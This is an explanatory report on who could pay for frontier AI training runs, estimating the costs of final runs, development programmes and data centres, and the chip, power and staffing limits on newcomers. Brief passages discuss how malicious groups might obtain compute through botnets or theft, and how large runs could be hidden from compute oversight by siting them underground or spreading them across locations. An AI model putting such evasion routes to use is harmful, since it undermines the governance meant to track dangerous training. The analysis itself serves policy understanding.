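# Who could pay for very large AI training runs: states, companies, wealthy individuals, criminal groups and pooled funds

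## What it means to fund a training run

A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the largest runs in data centres, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. Few organisations have paid for a run on that scale. Whether a government, a billionaire, a crime syndicate or a crowd of volunteers could also do so matters to anyone who wants to regulate the technology or is trying to guess who will hold the strongest models in a few years.

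Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. Training consists of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39; at one half the loss is 0.69. The developer ends up with a very long list of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without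 paying for the training again.

This prediction practice is called pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The final training run, which produces the released model, comes after many experiments and failed attempts. The development programme consists of all these runs and experiments, plus the staff and the data, and a newcomer starting from nothing has to fund all of it.

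### Why developers keep buying more compute

Compute means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, all of which require skilled people. Compute gets the most attention because spending more on it has so reliably improved models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's loss, a measure of its error, falls as a power of the compute used. In the best-known early fit, from 2020, the exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Later work changed the shape of the curves but still found strong returns to scale. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Rich Sutton had argued from the field's history that simple methods able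 to use more compute kept beating systems that relied on researchers' hand-coded knowledge.

Each step multiplies the one before, so the cost multiplies too. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023. Developers cover most of the gap by spending more, and training costs grow about 3.5-fold each year.

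Capability gains have not come from more compute alone, though, and even less from more pretraining compute alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the company's figures show little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that faster decline came from bigger runs and how much from better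 methods, because the company plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same plot against compute, which would also help anyone trying to work out what a rival's money could buy.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and the frontier

The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more compute, since Epoch AI can rank only those whose compute it can estimate.

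A number like that is easier to understand when converted into chips and days. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for training, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, a share known as utilisation, then 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100 days on about 145,000 H100s.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic, not how well the chips are connected, and chips that cannot exchange results quickly are much less useful for training than their H100-equivalents suggest.

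"Frontier" can mean either the most capable models at a given date or the largest training runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the second sense, counting a model if it was among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. A later Epoch AI analysis counted only the top five. But Epoch AI's term "frontier developers" includes, in principle, the leading Chinese laboratories, which compete on capability despite having less compute. A funder could therefore pay for one of the largest training runs without getting one of the most capable models, or the reverse.

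### Two sources of the question

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an early forum post, considers people like mass shooters, who are willing to accept great harm to themselves to hurt others. It discusses what such a person could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The code might come from published research, from infiltrating a laboratory or from theft. The hardware would come from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out for far less than the machines would cost to buy. The post suggests that a malicious group might therefore have more processing power, for a time, than the organisations developing AI.

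The argument then requires that at least one such actor exists, that at least one gets the code, and that at least one who has the code can use it to take control of the world. Assuming that AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, the author gives each a probability of 0.5, for a combined probability of about 1/8. These numbers are weakly supported. The author defends them by saying that it is hard to see what would justify much lower ones, and the last combines the hardware, the speed of the attack and everyone else's response in a single estimate.

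Commenters challenged the argument about motives. One replied that a murderer who wants to do as much harm as possible already has far better options than a mass shooting, yet we don't see people using them. Another tried to work out a personal route to AGI through acquaintances in the industry and put the odds at 20 million to one, or perhaps 10,000 to one with total dedication. The author answered that in a world of eight billion people it might take only one. Hardly anyone examined the claim about borrowed computing power, which is the part relevant to funding.

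That claim looks weak against current figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. A fair guess is that a hijacked home computer without a gaming card performs a trillion operations a second. At that rate, it would take about a thousand of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and well over a billion to match OpenAI, all passing their results over household internet connections.

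Hijacking real AI chips is a better option, at least in theory. The five developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The rest is a large target, but its owners are using it. Sastry and colleagues note that owners can easily expel hackers once they detect them, and that monitoring energy and compute use is one way to do so. To train a large model, a thief would have to run thousands of expensive machines at full capacity for weeks or months without being noticed.

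The second source is the nearly opposite assumption that only a few visible actors will carry out the largest runs. It underlies much of the policy writing on compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable, since they fill big buildings and draw megawatts of power. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Chips can be counted. And a handful of firms control key steps in making them. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues added the financial argument that if costs kept growing at the pace they had measured, only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models.

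If that is right, a regulator can watch a short list of organisations, but the list will stay short only if the regulator keeps raising the threshold. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, which was one in February 2025, will reach about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that training spread over many locations would be harder to spot.

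Concern about malicious groups has shifted towards models that already exist. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, worries that such groups could carry out cyberattacks or work on biological weapons with frontier models that anyone can use for a few hundred dollars. That is probably the right priority for preventing harm, because someone who wants to write malicious software has little reason to fund a training run first. A stronger reason to ask who could pay for a run is to understand who might come to control a leading model and how their rivals would respond.

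### Five kinds of funder

Possible funders fall into five kinds, according to where the money comes from and who decides how to use it.

- A company spends its revenue, or money from investors and lenders. This covers AI developers and the cloud firms that rent computers to them.
- A wealthy individual spends a personal fortune, directly or through a foundation, and answers to few other people.
- A state spends taxes, borrowing or resource income, sometimes through a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that the state owns.
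- A criminal or armed group gets its money through crime or through force, outside any government's authority.
- A pooled group combines money or machines from many contributors, few of whom could pay for a run alone.

Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, warns against a simple division between state and non-state actors, because models, people and cloud services move between the two. Two cases that blur this division matter especially for funding. North Korea gets money partly by theft, as a criminal gang does, but it also has territory, power stations and a government that won't arrest the people running the computers. When a state fund buys shares in a private AI laboratory, the laboratory's managers normally still choose what to train and who may use it. A government with a minority stake has therefore helped to pay for a frontier model without having one of its own.

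### Three tests

A candidate first needs enough disposable funds, meaning money it could spend on a new project after covering its costs and existing commitments. This is usually far less than its total budget or wealth. Most of a ministry's budget goes on salaries and existing programmes, and a billionaire's wealth may consist largely of shares that would fall in price if the owner sold them quickly.

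An actor also needs usable compute, meaning chips it can power, connect, staff and keep running for the length of a run. It doesn't have to own them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. But a seller or landlord has to agree, and customer checks and export controls exclude some buyers. Delay also leaves an actor further behind the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the largest runs kept growing at the rate they have since 2020, they would be about thirty times bigger by the time it opened.

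The third test is whether the resulting model would matter to a capability race, in which developers or states speed up because they fear that a rival will reach some capability first. A model can be useful or dangerous without affecting such a race. For example, a national model two years behind the best could serve a country's schools and hospitals very well without causing anyone in San Francisco or Beijing to speed up.

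A company can have the money for a very large training run but lack the machines. Huawei is one of the largest technology companies in the world, but US export controls keep it from buying the best foreign chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built around its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. That figure leaves out Huawei's other computing capacity, but a shortage of cash is unlikely to explain the gap. xAI had both the money and the machines for Grok 4, which it pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that assessments nonetheless did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the improvements in method that its competitors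 had found through expensive experiments.

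## What a frontier model costs: the final run, the development programme and the data centre

"The cost of training a model" can refer to three separate costs. The first is the cost of the final training run alone. The second is the cost of the whole development programme, which is several times as large. The third is the cost of the data centre, which must be built before any training can start.

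Which of these costs matters depends on what the developer already has. A government with a proven training method, experienced engineers and the use of somebody else's chips has to pay only for the final run. A newcomer that has to work out the method must pay for the whole development programme. If a data centre has to be built, the developer, a cloud company or a lender must put up the capital in advance. So a billionaire who could pay for a final run could not necessarily build a rival to OpenAI, which would be much harder.

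### The final run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a run by working out how many hours of chip time it needs and multiplying by the rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in operations per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the part in brackets is the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour.

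Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation it does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needs about 400 million chip-hours, or 167,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $0.8 billion. xAI didn't pay this rent, since it mostly uses its own machines, but the figure is a fair guide to what a tenant would pay for the same run.

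The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions. For pretraining, Denain and Wu let utilisation vary from 15% to 35% and the rent from $1.50 to $3.00. Over those ranges, the price of the Grok 4 calculation varies almost fivefold:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
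| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for a leading American developer. Denain and Wu chose their range for the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which has the same peak speed but slower memory and connections.

Reinforcement learning could raise the cost by more than any of this. In that stage the model spends much of its time generating text, and chips achieve lower utilisation doing that than in pretraining. Denain and Wu's assumptions for utilisation during reinforcement learning run from 1% to 20%, with one range in their main text and a lower one in their appendix. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the same amount of arithmetic would cost $1.8 billion instead of $0.8 billion.

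Less precise arithmetic lowers the cost. Denain and Wu put the H800 at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about 50% more than in 16-bit, which would bring the run down to $0.5 billion at 35% utilisation. Higher rents raise the cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, reports that chip-hour prices had risen by about 30% so far that year. At a rent of $2.60 instead of $2, the 16-bit run would cost $1.0 billion. A single cost figure for a frontier run therefore means little unless the assumed utilisation and rent are given with it.

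For developers that own their hardware, Cottier and colleagues calculated an amortised cost, which counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones come out, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of the hardware's starting value. On this basis GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware and energy, although the machines it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. The lower figure applies only if the owner has other work for the machines afterwards, which is true of Microsoft but may not be true of a group that wants only one model.

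Cottier and colleagues also priced the same runs at cloud companies' rental rates and got results about twice as high on average. They expected this because large developers either own their chips or negotiate private deals well below the advertised rates. Halving the $0.8 billion gives an amortised cost of around $0.4 billion for Grok 4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the amortised costs in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which is also about $0.4 billion.

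There is much less evidence about the largest models of 2026, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. One outsider guesses that they took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain, based on how many chips a leading company could probably have set aside for three months in late 2025. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, such a run would cost $2.1 billion. But the guess assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, and with those numbers the formula gives $0.9 billion.

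If training compute grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend, a frontier run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. That would cost $4.0 billion on the same chips at the same rent, or about $2.7 billion after a year's typical improvement in chips. This is an extrapolation, and developers may not have followed the trend.

Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, gives a higher estimate of $3–5 billion to train one frontier model, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* ("A closed AI model burns $5 billion and may be out of date in a few months"). Patel is also an outsider, and it is unclear which costs he includes. His figure is near the top of the plausible range for a final run but looks low for a whole development programme.

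### The development programme

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute between final runs and everything else. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research and development compute in their prospectuses when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, which allowed Denain and Wu to estimate the FLOP in each final run, apply the cost formula and calculate the share of that spending that went to final runs. Denain and Wu compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

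| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 cost about $500 million in total. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that other models generate for training), basic research and models that the company never released.

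The percentages are less exact than they look. Companies release a model some months after paying for the work, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rent and any uncertain FLOP counts. In each round they used one utilisation and one rent for all of a company's models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the errors would have partly cancelled out and the results would have seemed more certain than they are.

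MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate for training it is $18 million, about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share is more likely to be too high, because its disclosed total covers only compute bought from other companies and leaves out some machines that it owns.

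These are also shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job. These complications don't change the main finding that a final run accounts for less than half of what a company spends on research compute, even at the top of the interval. This held for a company spending billions and for two spending a few hundred million dollars or less.

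When Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four earlier models, they assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, based mainly on what was known about GPT-3 and two open models of similar size. The newer ratios are higher, at roughly 4 to 10. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, because a company's annual research budget also pays for basic research and work on later models, though anyone who wants to stay at the frontier needs that work too.

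The newer ratios, applied to the $0.8 billion Grok 4 calculation, imply a programme with between $3.5 billion and $8.4 billion of research compute. The lower end suits a funder who can copy leading developers. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, so it should be able to skip many failed experiments and put more of its money into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and according to Anthropic it had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from the Claude models to train its own. Z.ai is a counterexample, since the share of its spending that goes to final runs is close to OpenAI's. The evidence covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so the saving from copying could be large or close to nothing.

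Developers pay for staff as well as compute. Researchers and engineers, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied. The fraction hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284. Staff's share is lower in the figures that Epoch AI compiled from company accounts. MiniMax spent 15% of its total expenses on staff and 45% on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent 23% and 59% in the first half of the year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

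The leading American companies spend far more. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for customers. These figures are approximate because they come from press reports of Anthropic's own late-year projections. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

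Anthropic has since spent more in a single quarter than it did in all of 2025. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, which is growing threefold.

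Only part of Anthropic's compute spending goes to development. Research took about 60% of it in 2025, and the same share now would come to about $24 billion a year. The share may well be smaller now, because customers are using far more of the compute. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, nearly four times what it earned in the whole of 2025. Even a quarter of its present compute bill would pay for more than ten training runs like Grok 4's each year, at $0.8 billion each. An outsider who paid for one such run would be spending about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a week.

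### The data centre

Developers now measure their largest planned sites in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, which combines the running costs with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment.

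The figures describe a hypothetical site in the United States, owned by a large cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly charge, much as a bank calculates loan instalments. Each billion dollars of servers and network equipment becomes about $240 million a year, and each billion dollars of buildings, which last longer, becomes about $130 million. With running costs, the total is $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $8.5 billion a year for the gigawatt.

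The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the machines stay useful. It rises to about $13 billion if the owner has to replace them after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Nobody has yet run a site full of GB200s for seven years, so any estimate of their useful life is partly a guess about how fast better chips will arrive.

Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions: a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. A country that offered a developer free power would save it little, although power that is available immediately could be worth much more than the saving.

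Estimates of cost per gigawatt can differ because some count only the power for the servers and others count the power for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. The cost was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole facility, because cooling and other overheads use some of that power. The $38 billion figure counts only the power for the computing equipment, so the $44 billion figure is the one to compare it with.

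Real deals suggest that both are about right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders have committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of computing systems based on Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease. Other lenders have provided $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Together, these deals imply a cost of roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, with about $35 billion for the machines and $11 billion for the buildings. This is a rough estimate. The machines will draw somewhat more than a gigawatt, so they cost less than $35 billion per gigawatt, but the loans may not include money that the buildings' owners put in themselves.

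The yearly cost of $8.5 billion can also be used to price a final run. A run that filled the whole site for three months would use a quarter of that, or $2.1 billion. The outsider who guessed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 expects the largest models of 2027 to need about this much capacity to reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would use twelve times the compute of Grok 4 for less than three times the price worked out earlier. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic explain much of the difference, and an owner also avoids paying a landlord's profit.

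### Renting or owning

A developer can avoid the up-front cost by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, whereas Google and Meta own most of their machines. Renting is much cheaper for a single run. Colossus 2, which is approaching a gigawatt, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. About a ninth of that would complete the Grok 4 calculation in 100 days. If a site like this costs $38 billion, a ninth of it costs a little over $4 billion, while renting that capacity for 100 days costs $0.8 billion.

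But the owner still has the machines after the run and can use them for the experiments that take up most of a developer's compute. Owning the chips, or renting them on terms close to ownership, therefore makes more sense for anyone who will keep them in use for years. A short rental is better for a single run, if a provider with enough chips will agree to it.

Short-term compute rentals are expensive at the moment. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending for the period, according to figures it published before its planned sale of shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It told investors that this compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It said the extra expense, together with $2.0 billion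 of charges for matching employees' donations, turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

Anthropic did not disclose the size of the premium, but a newcomer would probably have to pay it. A company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue and years of dealings with every large cloud provider has more bargaining power than a foundation or a small country's ministry. The $2 an hour in the worked example is therefore probably too low for a first-time tenant.

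Long contracts are cheaper, but they leave the tenant with a debt much like an owner's. Anthropic is moving towards data centres that it controls more directly. Its partners will provide the sites and power, and it will lease the computing systems. The leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years before interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company expects this capacity to replace some of its costly short-term rentals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's commitments now total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and it will owe that money even if its next few models are poor.

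### How fast the bills are growing

Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs is close to what its other two trends imply. Dividing the fivefold growth in compute by the 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar gives about 3.4.

Longer runs have held down the number of chips that developers need. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, so some of the extra compute has come from using the same chips for longer. This saves money for developers who buy their chips, but not for those who rent them by the hour. Chips and training methods also improve so quickly that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. To keep compute growing at the same rate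 after that, developers would have to add chips even faster.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues had found slower growth, with the amortised cost of frontier runs having grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and warned that this might happen sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

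Amodei's forecast seems to have been early, at least for his main competitor, since OpenAI's final runs for 2024 cost about $500 million in total. The forecast by Cottier and colleagues has been fairly accurate. Their trend would have reached about $300 million by July 2025, a little below the $400 million that Grok 4 probably cost on an amortised basis. Had costs grown 3.5 times a year from GPT-4, they would have passed $700 million by then. The rise from GPT-4's $40 million to Grok 4's $400 million works out at about 2.7 times a year, which is between the two estimates but nearer the older one.

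Epoch AI's database therefore only partly supports the faster rate. Poleg's chart, which runs to July 2026, shows a tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4. That is about twofold a year, slower than either trend. But the chart can include only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and the newest closed models are the hardest to estimate. The companies' own accounts are more complete and show total compute spending growing three- or fourfold a year. However, they cover inference as well as training, so they don't show how fast training costs alone have grown.

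For a funder who needs several years to prepare, the assumed rate of cost growth matters more than most of the uncertainty in today's price. Over three years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies a cost by 14, and growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by 43. If a frontier run cost $0.8 billion at rental prices in mid-2025, one in mid-2028 would cost $11 billion at the lower rate and $34 billion at the higher.

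Even the leading developers may be unable to reach the higher figure. They have been able to expand so quickly partly because others were using most of the world's AI chips, and the share left to take from others is limited. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which their compute could hardly grow faster than the total supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth in compute. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

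## Why money alone does not buy a training cluster

If OpenAI and Anthropic could run short of chips to buy within a few years, a newcomer with no suppliers, site or staff is in a much weaker position. It also has to get any chips it buys installed and running. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to first use, or 12 million if they take six. On those assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI compute sold by then was not yet running, even though experienced companies owned most of it.

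### Chips, power, connections and engineers

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that supplies these chips with data. Large cloud companies reserve this output well in advance, so a late buyer needs a supplier willing to allocate it some. The buyer would need only a small share of the chips sold each year. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which implies sales of around 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 167,000, less than a week of those sales. The main difficulty is that a supplier who sold these chips to a new buyer would have to sell fewer to an existing customer, who will probably place a bigger order the next year.

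The chips then need a site with power. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, though the sites Epoch AI has tracked range from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI works out these times from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It counts from the start of construction, so the times exclude any months spent finding land and negotiating with a power company.

One run needs much less than a gigawatt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that ratio a run on 167,000 of them would need a little under 200 megawatts. Newer chips would need closer to 100 megawatts. Many countries could supply that. Britain, for example, could power one large run with well under 1% of its generating capacity, but it would struggle to power an industry that does such runs all the time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates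 that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of generating capacity in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in Britain.

Fast connections matter because the chips have to work as one machine. In a common arrangement, each group of chips processes a share of the text and calculates how the weights should change, and all the groups combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the results come to 2 terabytes. A 400-gigabit link in an AI data centre moves that in 40 seconds, while a 100-megabit home connection takes about 44 hours. Real clusters are faster because they split the transfer across thousands of links and continue calculating during it. Spreading the same chips across ten ordinary data centres would make them much less useful for training,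 although some groups have trained smaller models over the internet by exchanging results less often.

A training cluster also needs skilled engineers to keep it running. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Its engineers still kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 167,000 would have one about every 18 minutes. A less experienced team would need more chip-hours for the same run. A run that takes 100 days at 35% utilisation takes 233 days at 15%. Few people have managed a run this large, and most of them work for companies that a newcomer would be competing with.

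### A stranger with $5 billion

Suppose that in December 2026 an unknown company has $5 billion in cash and wants to finish a frontier-scale training run within a year. Its bank will already have asked where the money came from.

If the stranger decides to buy, it can afford about 130 megawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that much power would run around 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 85 days. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and by the outside estimate mentioned earlier, the largest runs of 2027 may use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would take the stranger nearly three years.

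Even the smaller run leaves only nine months to order the chips, find a site, connect the power and get everything working. This is possible. xAI said that it built its first Memphis cluster, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024. But it used an existing factory building, and its owner, Elon Musk, was already a large Nvidia customer through Tesla. The stranger would probably spend most of its time waiting for chips and a grid connection, and extra money would only partly help with either.

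It would also have trouble keeping the project secret. The chip supplier, the server maker, the power company and the local planning office would all know about a large new customer. Anyone with satellite images could find out too, because, as Epoch AI points out, the chillers that cool so many chips are hard to hide.

Renting looks like a much better option, provided enough chips are available. At $2.60 per chip-hour, a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $1.0 billion, which leaves $4 billion for experiments, staff and mistakes. If the stranger spent everything on a single run, it could rent about 800,000 H100s for 100 days and perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the mid-2026 trend in training compute. However, 800,000 H100s is more than half the capacity of the largest known data centre.

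A deal that Anthropic made in the spring of 2026 shows how scarce large blocks of compute have become. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, and the money goes to a direct competitor. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the real price must be lower. Even at $5.70, the Grok 4 calculation would cost $2.3 billion, which the stranger could pay.

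The stranger therefore has to find 167,000 connected chips that nobody else has reserved. Most cluster owners would rather sign a contract for several years than rent out a cluster for three months and then look for another tenant, though an offer to pay in full upfront might persuade one of them. If the stranger's owners were respectable and known to the provider, it could plausibly get a cluster of this size by late 2027. A run at the 2027 frontier would be much harder to arrange, because it might need a full gigawatt of data center capacity for three months, and hardly anyone will have that much free to rent out.

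A developer that rents chips also depends on its cloud provider until the run ends. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can cut off access at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip once it has left the country. The provider also bills by the chip-hour, so it knows roughly how much computation each customer is doing and would find a run of 400 million chip-hours hard to overlook.

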